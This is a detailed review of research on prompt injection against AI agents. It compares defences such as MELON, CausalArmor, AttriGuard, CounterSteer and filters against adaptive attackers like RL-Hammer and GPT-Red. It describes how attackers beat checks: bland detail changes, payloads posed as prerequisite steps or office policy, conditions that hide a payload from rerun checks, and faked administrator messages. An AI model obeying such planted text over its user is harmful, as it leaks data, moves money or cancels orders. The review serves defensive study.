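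All of these models already have successors. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Anthropic's newest models are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security firm PromptArmor. It uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, during which an attacker tries to steal data or install ransomware. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark in which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm has an interest in finding weaknesses, but if its claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon can still be hijacked despite perfect scores on other tests.

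### Why a low rate isn't a guarantee

Critics object that training leaves the underlying flaw in place. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Like David C, manveerc compares prompt injection to SQL injection, and adds that nobody solved SQL injection by training a database to recognise suspicious input.

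The SecAlign formula helps explain the worry. Training lowers the average loss over the examples the developers thought of, but it doesn't limit the loss on any single unusual input, and an attacker can search for one where the loss is high.

The post by manveerc also suggests, less convincingly, that resistance levels off and that going from an 8% attack success rate to zero may be impossible. Five months after Sonnet 4.6's card, the rate for Opus 5 in computer use was 0.25% with probes. That isn't zero, and the two tests may have used different attacks, but there is no sign of a floor near 8%.

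manveerc also calculates that an agent doing 50 tasks a day would be compromised about four times a day at a rate of 8%. That assumes every task contains an attack as good as the ones in the test. If one task in a thousand did, the agent would be compromised about once in 250 days. For an agent with access to a company's bank account, that is still far too often.

AI companies largely accept the objection. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Fortune reports that OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access. Following that advice would have made the ShadowLeak attack harder.

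Anthropic replies that its tests are harsher than real life. Its test attackers optimise against the scenarios and get many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with each failure. This argument is strongest for an agent inside a company with private settings, and weaker for a product that anyone can buy, because attackers can practise on their own copy, as Radware did with Deep Research. Anthropic also relies on layered defences. An attack on auto mode has to get past one check on what the model reads and another on what it does.

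In August 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny wrote that training, probes and a classifier together could reduce the success of unseen attacks to approximately zero. Anthropic had hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably no higher than about 0.4%.

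A security researcher later tried an attack designed for Claude Code. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, wunderwuzzi (2026) reports that the agent, when simply asked to summarise a website, ran the attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts. The sample was small, but a rate of 0.4% would be very unlikely to produce that result. Auto mode, which replaces the prompts that ask a person to approve each action, had become Claude Code's default that month. The researcher advises users to keep the agent in an isolated environment and monitor it, even with auto mode on.

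## Testing which text is driving the agent's next action

Some defences check each tool call before it runs, rather than relying on the model to ignore planted text. They change part of what the agent has read and see whether it still proposes the same call. This shows whether the user's request or a tool result prompted the call. These checks reduce hijacking by stock attacks to almost nothing, but they are much less reliable when the attacker wants something the user might plausibly have asked for.

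### Running the step again without the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs every step twice. The second run keeps the tool results but replaces the user's request and the agent's earlier actions with a neutral prompt to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs produce the same tool call, the tool results were enough to cause it without the user's request, so MELON stops the agent.

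In the mailbox example, an agent rerun without the request for a summary would probably still search for the password-reset email, because the stranger's message contains that instruction. It would have no reason to open the third unread email, so that call would pass the test.

MELON scores how similar the two calls are, so they don't have to be identical. For an email, it compares the recipient and ignores the content. It also keeps the calls from earlier second runs, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting on the attacker's. MELON compares only the calls, not the text the model writes around them. When the researchers also compared that text, 17.3% of attacks succeeded, against 0.95% with calls alone.

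MELON cut the average success rate of four stock attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo from 16.1% to 0.2%, while roughly doubling the number of model calls. It also stopped 9 of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, not errors. That's fair, but stopping the agent still leaves the user's task unfinished.

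Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 73% needed no tool call because the attacker only wanted the agent to tell the user something, such as to make an expensive purchase.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. If many second runs, each with a different neutral prompt, vote on whether a call is suspicious, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

exp(−2nd²)

where n is the number of runs and d is the distance between their average score and the threshold. With 100 runs and a distance of 0.2, the bound is about 0.03%. But that means 100 extra model calls at every step, and the formula assumes that the runs make independent mistakes. They all use the same model to read the same planted text, so an attack that fools one may well fool most of them.

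### Removing one text at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each text contributes to an action. They do this only before actions with serious consequences, such as sending a message or making a payment. The software removes the user's request from the context and calculates how much less likely the proposed action becomes, then repeats this for each tool result. For a text X and a proposed action Y, the score is

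influence of X = [log P(Y | everything) − log P(Y | everything except X)] ÷ number of tokens in Y

By default, CausalArmor flags any tool result that influences the agent's next action more than the user's request does. Developers can make it stricter, so that it also flags tool results with nearly as much influence as the request.

Suppose the mailbox agent is about to forward the reset email, and the call is 20 tokens long. These numbers are invented:

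| What the model has read | Log probability of the call |
|---|---|
| Everything | −10 |
| Everything except the user's request | −12 |
| Everything except the stranger's email | −50 |

The request has an influence of (−10 + 12) ÷ 20 = 0.1, and the stranger's email has an influence of (−10 + 50) ÷ 20 = 2.0. CausalArmor therefore flags the email. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.0 means that removing the email makes each token of the call about seven times less likely on average.

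Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities this requires, so a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates them in the agent's place.

A language model then strips instructions from the flagged text while trying to keep the facts. The software also blanks out everything the agent has thought since it read that text, because the agent may have already restated the attacker's instruction as its own plan, as in step 4 of the mailbox example. The agent then chooses its next action again. In one run without blanking, the agent sent the attacker money even though the planted instruction was gone, because the plan was still in its earlier thoughts. Blanking reduced the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

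### What a dominant tool result means

In AgentDojo, Kim and colleagues found that the user's request usually had the most influence on an important action when there was no attack. In successful hijackings, its influence fell sharply, often to nearly zero, and a single tool result dominated. These results are the closest available measure of a tool result outweighing the initial prompt.

The measurement begins once the agent has already chosen the attacker's action, so it doesn't show that tool results are generally more persuasive than prompts. A request for a summary gives no reason to forward a password-reset email, so the support for that action has to come from elsewhere, almost by definition. The comparisons by Guo and colleagues and by Sehwag and colleagues measured how often an instruction succeeds, and on most models instructions in the user's messages succeeded far more often than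 those in tool results. The two findings are compatible. Planted text seldom redirects a recent model, but when it does, it can determine the next action almost alone.

The scores can also miss influential text. If two emails contain the same instruction, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both may appear to have little influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to spread influence over several texts, but they think this would be difficult because one particular text usually triggers the action.

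A tool result can also be the main influence on an agent's next action for innocent reasons. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice but leaves out her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so the transfer depends heavily on a tool result even though the user chose Alice as the recipient.

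The researchers built 24 such cases and rebuilt CausalArmor's score from its published description. Moving the needed detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result made the same authorised action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. The score shifted by an average of 1.18 with Llama 3.3 70B and 1.01 with Gemma 3 12B. An unauthorised action, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, looked more like an attack than the authorised one, but by only 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. At thresholds that flagged no authorised actions, the score caught only 25% of unauthorised ones with Llama and 38% with Gemma.

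This is a serious problem for a defence that blocks whatever it flags. It matters less for CausalArmor, which cleans the flagged text and lets the agent try again, because a good cleaner would leave Alice's account number in place.

### Weakening the tool result

Like MELON, *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent a second time, but it allows a tool call that the agent proposes again, whereas MELON treats such a call as suspicious. AttriGuard's second run keeps the user's request and the agent's past actions, but a language model first rewrites the tool results to keep the information but remove the commands. An order to send a report, for example, becomes a statement that the text mentions sending one. If the agent no longer proposes the call, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

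The agent continues to work from the original tool results, and AttriGuard uses the rewritten ones only as a check. When the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini work directly from the rewritten text, no attacks succeeded either, but utility without an attack fell to 62%, from 71% with the normal version.

These are results against AgentDojo's stock message, in percent. Utility is measured without an attack:

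| Defence and model | Attack success, before and after | Utility, before and after | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 51.0 / 0.95 | 80.4 / 68.0 | About twice the model calls |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5 / 0.6 | 53.6 / 56.3 | 30% more time |
| CausalArmor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3 / 0.0 | 89.4 / 82.5 | 27% more time |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1 / 0.1 | 92.8 / 86.6 | 22% more time |
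| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0 / 0.0 | 57.6 / 67.4 | 2.8 times the time |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1 / 0.0 | 59.8 / 54.4 | 2.9 times the time |

The running times aren't directly comparable, because CausalArmor's come from harmless tasks and AttriGuard's from tasks under attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, CausalArmor took nearly twice as long under this attack as the undefended agent. The table also doesn't show how an attack affects the user's task. MELON ends the run when it detects a hijacking, and with MELON, GPT-4o's utility under this attack fell from 54% to 33%.

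AttriGuard's zeros exclude 62 of the 944 cases. In those 62, either the attack needed no tool call or the user had let outside text decide what to do. MELON had trouble with the same two kinds of case.

### Attackers who know about the check

The attacker in these tests used fixed messages and did not know about the defence. He et al. also tried an attacker that had a description of the defence, could see which calls it blocked, and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. AttriGuard, using stricter rewriting than in the main tests, kept the attack success rate to 6.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit to 500 attempts made no difference on Gemini. Against MELON, the success rate on Gemini rose from zero to 82%.

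CausalArmor was also tested against a different kind of adaptive attacker. In a simulated online shop from a benchmark called DoomArena, a hostile language model read the conversation between customer and agent and rewrote entries in the product catalogue as it went. CausalArmor cut the attacker's success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. Utility without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and tasks took 38% longer. Kim and colleagues don't list knowledge of CausalArmor among this attacker's advantages. An attacker with a copy of the small scoring model could practise against it.

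Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard on their matched cases. It blocked 47% of authorised calls and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge that AttriGuard uses for unclear cases was stricter with unauthorised calls, but more than half of those calls exactly matched a call in the second run, so AttriGuard allowed them without using the judge.

AttriGuard did much better when the researchers let agents run 14 ordinary tasks to the end, five times each. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of 13 correct blocks, but after none of the nine mistaken ones. In the version the researchers tested, a block could also cause the software to skip its check on the agent's next calls, as happened with 18 of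 168 important calls.

### Attention inside the model

All of these methods infer influence from what the model does. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine its internal computation. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined attention, which is how each layer of a model weighs the earlier tokens as it processes the next. The study used Qwen3.5-27B and 90 attacks from AgentDojo, of which 28 had succeeded, 30 had partly succeeded and 32 had failed.

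In the model's middle-to-late layers (31 to 47), planted text received more attention when the attack succeeded. The model was confident in its next output when it either followed the text or ignored it, and much less certain when it followed the text only partly. The researchers conclude that the model follows planted text once its attention to that text passes a threshold.

They tested this explanation with three interventions:

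| Intervention | Cases in which the agent's behaviour flipped |
|---|---|
| Block attention to the planted text in layers 31–47 | 9 of 28 successful attacks |
| The same in layers 3–27 | 4 of 28 |
| The same in layers 51–63 | 3 of 28 |
| Swap internal states between a payload's first and last versions | 1 or 2 of 28, depending on direction |
| Strongly reduce attention to the planted text in layers 31–47 | 10 of 28 successful attacks |
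| Strongly increase it | 15 of 32 failed attacks |

Increasing attention made many failed attacks work, which is good evidence that attention helps cause hijacking. The evidence that these particular layers matter is weaker. A difference between 9 and 4 out of 28 could easily be chance, and 19 attacks still succeeded when the model couldn't attend to the planted text in those layers, so other layers must carry some of its influence. The share of flipped cases rose fairly steadily as the researchers strengthened the intervention, though each attack could still have flipped abruptly at its own threshold.

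Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce attention to all outside input. They didn't test how well an agent would then do its normal work, and they studied only one model.

### Subtracting the signal to obey

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) built a working defence from a related idea. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates from layer to layer. Russinovich compared a model's activations when it followed an embedded instruction with its activations when it resisted. The average difference gives a direction, d, which should represent the model's tendency to treat text as an instruction.

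Such a difference might accompany obedience without causing it, so Russinovich tested whether changing it changes the model's behavior. Subtracting the direction should make the model obey planted text less, and adding it should have the opposite effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding it raised the attack success rate from 13.5% to 55.8%. Four of the five models responded as predicted to both subtraction and addition. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, already obeyed every time, so adding the direction couldn't raise its rate.

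CounterSteer subtracts the direction from every token of every tool result as the model reads it:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) ÷ ‖h − ασd‖

Here h is the token's original activations, σ is how much activations typically vary along d, and α sets the strength. The rest of the formula keeps the overall size of the activations unchanged. CounterSteer treats all tool results the same way, so it has no detector for an attacker to fool. It needs no extra model calls and adds negligible time, but the developer must be able to alter the model's internal calculations.

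These are the results on 180 AgentDojo cases, in percent. Utility is the number of user tasks completed without an attack, relative to the undefended model:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5 | 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9 | 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2 | 5.6 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100 |

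An attacker that kept rewriting its text against the defended agent succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% on Qwen3-30B, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% on the undefended models. Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact direction and strength, along with full access to the model's calculations. This attacker succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases, but its text did no better than a plain injection against the undefended model, so the attack method may have been weak.

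The experiments complicate the theory of role confusion from Ye and colleagues, who argued that models obey planted text because they mistake its source. On gpt-oss-20b, CounterSteer worked well when Russinovich combined its direction with one that separates user text from tool text. On Qwen3-30B, the best version left out the second direction. A model may therefore represent a text's source separately from whether to obey the text, and the connection between the two seems to vary by model.

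### When the planted action fits the user's request

The attacks that still beat AttriGuard all tried to make the agent visit a particular website. The successful text no longer told the agent to go there. It only mentioned that the site had more information, and an agent looking for information might reasonably open it. The text contained no command for the rewriting step to remove, so the call survived the check. He and colleagues think the user's task plausibly authorised such a visit. But opening a link can still be harmful, as in ShadowLeak, which carried data out that way.

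CounterSteer has a similar weakness. In Russinovich's tests, an attacker that could try 24 wordings against gpt-oss-20b made the agent call a tool the user never asked for in 3 of 18 cases, but changed a detail in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of a payment, in 13 of 18. The most successful wordings were bland corrections to the detail. Russinovich could detect the model's decision to use the attacker's detail only when the model was writing that detail into the call. CounterSteer acts earlier, while the model is reading the tool result, and applying it while the model writes the call didn't solve the problem.

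All of these methods would struggle when an attacker alters data that the user's task requires. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in the latest email, and an attacker has changed the account number on it. The user did request a payment, and a genuine invoice would also have supplied the account number, so a measure of influence would give about the same result for both. To notice the fraud, the agent would need information from elsewhere, such as the account this supplier used last time. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm calls that AttriGuard flags, but AttriGuard would have no reason to flag this one.

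## Filters and warnings under attacks designed to beat them

Developers can also change or screen the text a model reads without changing the model itself. These defences need few resources, and several look strong against known attacks. When a filter called PIGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of AgentDojo's standard injections succeeded, but an automated attacker that revised its text after each failure succeeded in 71% of scenarios.

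### Marking, reminding, filtering and parsing

Marking, often called spotlighting, puts delimiters around each tool result and adds a prompt instruction to ignore any commands between them. A reminder repeats the user's request after the tool result, so the agent reads the request again just before acting. A classifier is a small separate model that scores how much a text resembles an injection and blocks text that scores above a threshold.

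Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, propose giving the agent only the data it needs from a tool's result. An agent that needs an email address might look up a contact and also receive a phone number, a description and comments, any of which could contain a payload. Before the call, a language model specifies what data to expect, in what format and within what limits. After the call, it extracts only that data for the agent, in this case the email address.

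Parsing can't help much when the agent needs the whole text, as in the mailbox example. In those cases, the defense shows the text to the model and checks whether the model calls a tool in response. If it does, the model deletes the words that triggered the call.

These are results against AgentDojo's stock message, in percent, with utility measured without an attack:

| Defence | gpt-oss-120b, attack success | gpt-oss-120b, utility | Qwen3-32B, attack success | Qwen3-32B, utility |
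|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 61.9 | 29.8 | 83.5 |
| Marking | 23.3 | 70.1 | 25.1 | 80.4 |
| Reminder | 14.8 | 69.1 | 16.9 | 77.3 |
| Classifier | 4.1 | 39.2 | 6.3 | 37.1 |
| Parsing, then the tool-call check | 0.5 | 48.5 | 0.1 | 45.4 |

The two defences that stopped most attacks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. Parsing alone did better on Qwen3-32B when the parser could see the whole conversation. The agent completed 72.2% of its tasks, and the average attack success rate was 0.69%. That average counts the runs without an attack as zero, so the rate over the three attacks was about 0.9%.

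Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses attacks that change only a detail. If a planted note gives a false address for the doctor the user wants to pay, the parser passes it on because the format is right. They also tested only stock messages, so their results don't show how well parsing would work against an attacker who wrote payloads to fit the fields it lets through.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

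Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences fall into four families:

| Family | Defences |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Marking, reminders, RPO |
| Training | StruQ, Meta-SecAlign, Circuit Breakers |
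| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret tests | Data Sentinel, MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content, and the other ten are meant to stop injections.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker, all of which propose a text, see how well it does and revise it. Gradient search uses the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. The researchers found it unreliable and used it only on RPO. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on how well its attempts did. Automated search keeps a pool of promising texts, has one language model write variations and another score the results, and continues for up to 800 queries. The fourth kind of attacker was human, with more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

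On 80 AgentDojo cases, the automated search produced these results. Rates are in percent, and the median number of queries counts only the scenarios that the attacker eventually broke:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stock / adaptive | Median queries | Utility | GPT-5 Mini, stock / adaptive | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 100 | 13 | 74 | 0 / 75 | 58 |
| Marking | 28 / 99 | 14 | 75 | 0 / 47 | 73.5 |
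| Reminder | 21 / 95 | 14 | 73 | 0 / 69 | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15 / 90 | 30 | 39 | 0 / 81 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 / 94 | 21 | 72 | 0 / 75 | 45 |
| PIGuard | 0 / 71 | 46 | 39 | 0 / 49 | 82 |
| Model Armor | 28 / 90 | 22 | 59 | 0 / 56 | 76 |
| MELON | 0 / 89 | 20 | 58 | 0 / 71 | 110 |

The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, the trained model described earlier, rose from near zero to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested, and RPO in 98% of cases.

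Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, marking lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Results varied widely between runs of the search, so some of the drop may be luck, though 28 points over 80 cases is a large gap. In the table, Model Armor and PromptGuard hardly reduced even the stock attack's success on Gemini.

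The people did better than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with one run of the search, but the best of the three people who attempted all 29 also did better than the search, succeeding in 75%.

Many successful payloads contained nothing that looked like an attack. One type presents the harmful action as a step the agent must complete before it can finish the user's task. Reminding the agent of the task doesn't help, because the harmful action appears to be part of it. Another type reads like a routine office policy, so a filter that blocked it would also block a lot of genuine mail.

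The secret tests failed in a similar way. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the key. The attacker learned to redefine terms in the user's task instead of replacing the task, so the model still repeated the key. MELON reruns each step without the user's request, and an attacker who knew this could add a condition that kept the payload inactive in the rerun. With Llama 3.3 70B, 76% of attacks succeeded when the attacker didn't know about MELON, and 95% succeeded when the attacker did.

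### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Suppose p(a) is the chance that a planted text *a* succeeds against a defence. A fixed test reports the average of p(a) over the texts in its collection, but an attacker needs only one text with a high p(a), and can look anywhere:

highest p(a) over all possible texts ≥ average p(a) over the test collection

If a defence always stops 99 of 100 known attack messages and never stops the other one, the attack success rate on that set is 1%, but an attacker who finds the message that gets through can succeed every time by using it.

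The collection isn't a random sample of attacks, either. Researchers published those messages because the attacks worked on earlier models without the defence, and the defence's developers could study them. A classifier trained on such messages may learn their wording and miss the same request in different words. Image recognition had the same problem with pictures altered to fool a classifier. According to Nasr and colleagues, training against ready-made attacks gave little protection there, and only generating new attacks during training gave real robustness.

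Their own test deliberately assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A failed attack would not prove a defence secure, since a better attacker might succeed.

### Attackers that learn

Early automated attacks on agents had little feedback to learn from. *Learning to Inject*, by Chen, Zhang and Tramer, explains that an attack must make the agent call a particular tool with the right details, and random text almost never does. The attacker usually learns only that an attempt failed, not how close it came.

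The difficulty is visible in a common training method called GRPO, in which the attacking model writes a group of payloads for the same goal. Each payload gets a result r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the method adjusts the model according to

advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one payload in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so the model learns to write payloads more like the successful one. If all eight fail, every result equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

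Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained an attacker, RL-Hammer, on an easy model and a well-defended one at the same time. It earned part of the reward for beating either model and the full reward for beating both. Tricks it found on the easy model occasionally worked on the well-defended one, which was enough for it to start learning. On 100 InjecAgent cases kept out of training, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. The best fixed or transferred attack succeeded 3% and 0% of the time.

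The attacker was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a single server. Its payloads got past three of four detectors when the model had not been trained to evade them, and past all four when it was rewarded for evading them.

Attackers trained against one model succeeded against some other models but not all. The attacker trained on GPT-4o also succeeded 70% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, but only 1% of the time against GPT-5 and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker trained on the small Meta-SecAlign model succeeded 99% of the time against the large one. A company that releases a small version of a defended model may therefore be helping attackers train to beat the large version.

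Later attacks use even smaller models. The attacker in *Learning to Inject* (2026) has 1.5 billion parameters, and the one in *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) has 4 billion. Yin, Geng and colleagues made training work against strong defences by giving rare successes extra weight and encouraging the attacker to vary its payloads. They trained it on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, then tested eight defences on 13 datasets. No defence both resisted the attacker and stayed useful when there was no attack.

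Developers of new defences have started to test against attackers like these. *Heads of Security* (2026) trains RL-Hammer against its own defence and against GPT-5.6 Luna. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one case where RL-Hammer learned to make an undefended Llama model transfer $500 but failed against the trained version. A single case is weak evidence, but both models had rejected the stock version of that attack, so a test using only the stock version would have shown no difference between them.

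### Training attacker and defender together

Developers can train a model against an attacker that also learns. OpenAI did this on a large scale with an attacker model called GPT-Red, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The attacker can change one tool result or a few ordinary files, and can try drafts on the defending model before submitting one. It earns a reward when its attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against several defenders at once because, with only one, it tended to settle on a narrow type of attack. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

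GPT-Red started with blunt commands and later discovered thought injection on its own. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It faked signs that its message came from a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Only one of the recorded attacks from Gray Swan's contest succeeded against the new model, and the researchers attributed that to a grading error. When GPT-Red attacked it live in the same scenarios, under 4% of attempts succeeded, but a new attacker of equal skill would be a harder test because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Against the strongest GPT-Red attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also did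 much worse on Gray Swan's later benchmark than on the recorded contest attacks, and Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried joint training of attacker and defender on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can plant text at several points in one task and revise later payloads after seeing how the agent responded to earlier ones. The defender scores 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing, and −1 for being hijacked, so refusing to work never earns a positive score. Both sides also practise against older versions of each other, which keeps the defender from forgetting how to handle earlier attacks.

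In a final stage, the trained attackers target two stronger models, and the defender learns from the runs in which those models stayed safe and finished the task. These are the results in percent:

| Version | Attack success, the study's own test | Safe task completion, own test | Attack success, AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
| After joint training | 25.8 | 54.8 | 15.8 |
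| After the final stage | 0.2 | 76.2 | 14.1 |

Most of the improvement on the study's own test came from copying stronger models, but joint training also mattered. When the researchers skipped joint training and also used examples based on fixed attacks, 15.0% of attacks still succeeded after the final stage.

The results are weaker on AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and the final stage hardly reduced their success. Zhang and colleagues note that their attacker shares the defender's base model and could miss weaknesses that a different attacker would find, and the 14.1% suggests that it did miss some. On the study's own test, making eight attempts per case, spread over four older attackers, also raised the success rate from 0.25% to 4.97%.

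### Tests that take the defence into account

MetaPI, a toolkit released in November 2026, turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests. In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) applied it to personal-assistant, customer-service and command-line tasks. A language model examines a normal run, finds text that an outsider could have written and chooses a goal for the attacker. Another model then revises the payload for up to 12 rounds and can use a description of the defence to do so.

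In the toolkit, whether a text counts as an injection also depends on who owns it. An applicant who claims in a CV to be a security expert may be lying, but the claim is within an applicant's role. A CV that tells the agent to hire the applicant goes beyond that role and counts as an injection. By the same rule, a supplier who inflates the amount on its own invoice is committing ordinary fraud, but an unrelated email that changes the amount is an injection.

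Each cell below gives attack success and then utility without an attack, in percent, for agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Defence | AppWorld (assistant) | VitaBench (customer service) | Terminal-Bench (command line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 / 82.5 | 45.9 / 96.0 | 44.4 / 82.2 |
| Marking | 25.0 / 80.4 | 20.0 / 92.6 | 37.8 / 77.8 |
| Reminder | 20.8 / 73.6 | 24.7 / 88.8 | 22.2 / 68.9 |
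| Data Sentinel | 41.7 / 77.1 | 43.5 / 92.5 | 28.9 / 73.3 |
| MELON | 35.4 / 65.1 | 25.9 / 88.5 | 26.7 / 66.7 |

The two simplest defences did at least as well as the more elaborate ones on most of these tests, and marking reduced utility only slightly. Marking did better here than Nasr and colleagues found on Gemini, perhaps because these attacks had only 12 rounds of revision, compared with 800 queries. Still, at least a fifth of the attacks succeeded in every cell. Meta-SecAlign let through only 2.1% of attacks on AppWorld, but it completed just 22.9% of the tasks there. That low completion rate may be due to the older Llama model it runs on rather than to the defence itself.

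On AppWorld, attacks that changed part of an action the agent was already going to take, such as the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. Wang and colleagues also report success rates above 20% on AppWorld for two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports far lower rates for Sonnet 5, but it used different attacks and counted individual attempts, whereas MetaPI's rates were measured after several rounds of revision.

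### Finding where an attack entered

If some attacks will get through, it helps to be able to find them afterwards. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a detector in *DriftNet* on their AgentDrift collection, whose labels appeared in the mailbox example. The detector reads the record of a finished run, classifies the whole run and labels every step, with a separate label for an injection that the agent resisted. Someone cleaning up after an attack can then see which source to distrust and which actions to undo.

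DriftNet is small, adding under two million trained parameters to an existing model that turns text into numbers. It also checks whether an action involves a recipient outside the user's known contacts, because forwarding a document may be routine or theft depending on who receives it.

DriftNet had an F1 score of 0.983 on tasks unlike those in its training data. F1 combines the share of hijacked runs it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect. In 98.7% of attacked runs, it identified the exact step where the injection entered. It raised no alarm on 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an attack, and flagged 2.9% of harmless runs containing suspicious-looking material. It caught 98.6% of the hijacks in which the agent strayed briefly and then resumed its task, while a simple classifier trained on the same data caught 11.1%.

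These scores probably overstate how well DriftNet would do on real records. One language model generated the whole collection, and the names and organisations it invented are so unevenly distributed that looking them up classifies 86% of runs correctly. DriftNet's contact check ignores names, but the text DriftNet reads includes them. The published tests also don't include an attacker who knows about the detector.

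DriftNet works on recorded runs and can't block an action, but an operator who learns which step was poisoned can remove the source before another agent reads it.

### What it costs to get past a filter

Defenders reply that even an imperfect filter makes attacks harder, and Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They call detectors limited but useful, because detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. The surveys of the public web found mostly crude attacks, so a filter may block a large share of the attacks an agent meets today.

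There is some evidence that skilled attackers also need more attempts to beat these defenses. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the automated search needed a median of 13 queries to break an undefended scenario, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. The PIGuard median excludes the 29% of scenarios that remained unbroken after 800 queries. In one task of the human contest, on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended thinking, the success rate was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it, or about nine submissions per success compared with about 250.

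In one of the contest's tasks, however, people attacking Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking succeeded in 32.5% of submissions with the Protect AI filter and 12.8% without it. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to hijack, so differences in who took part, or how much they had practised, probably explain the rise. Such differences could also explain the fall with MELON.

On Gemini, the PIGuard filter raised the attacker's median number of queries by 33, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The extra queries matter much less when the attacker can make them on a private copy of the product.

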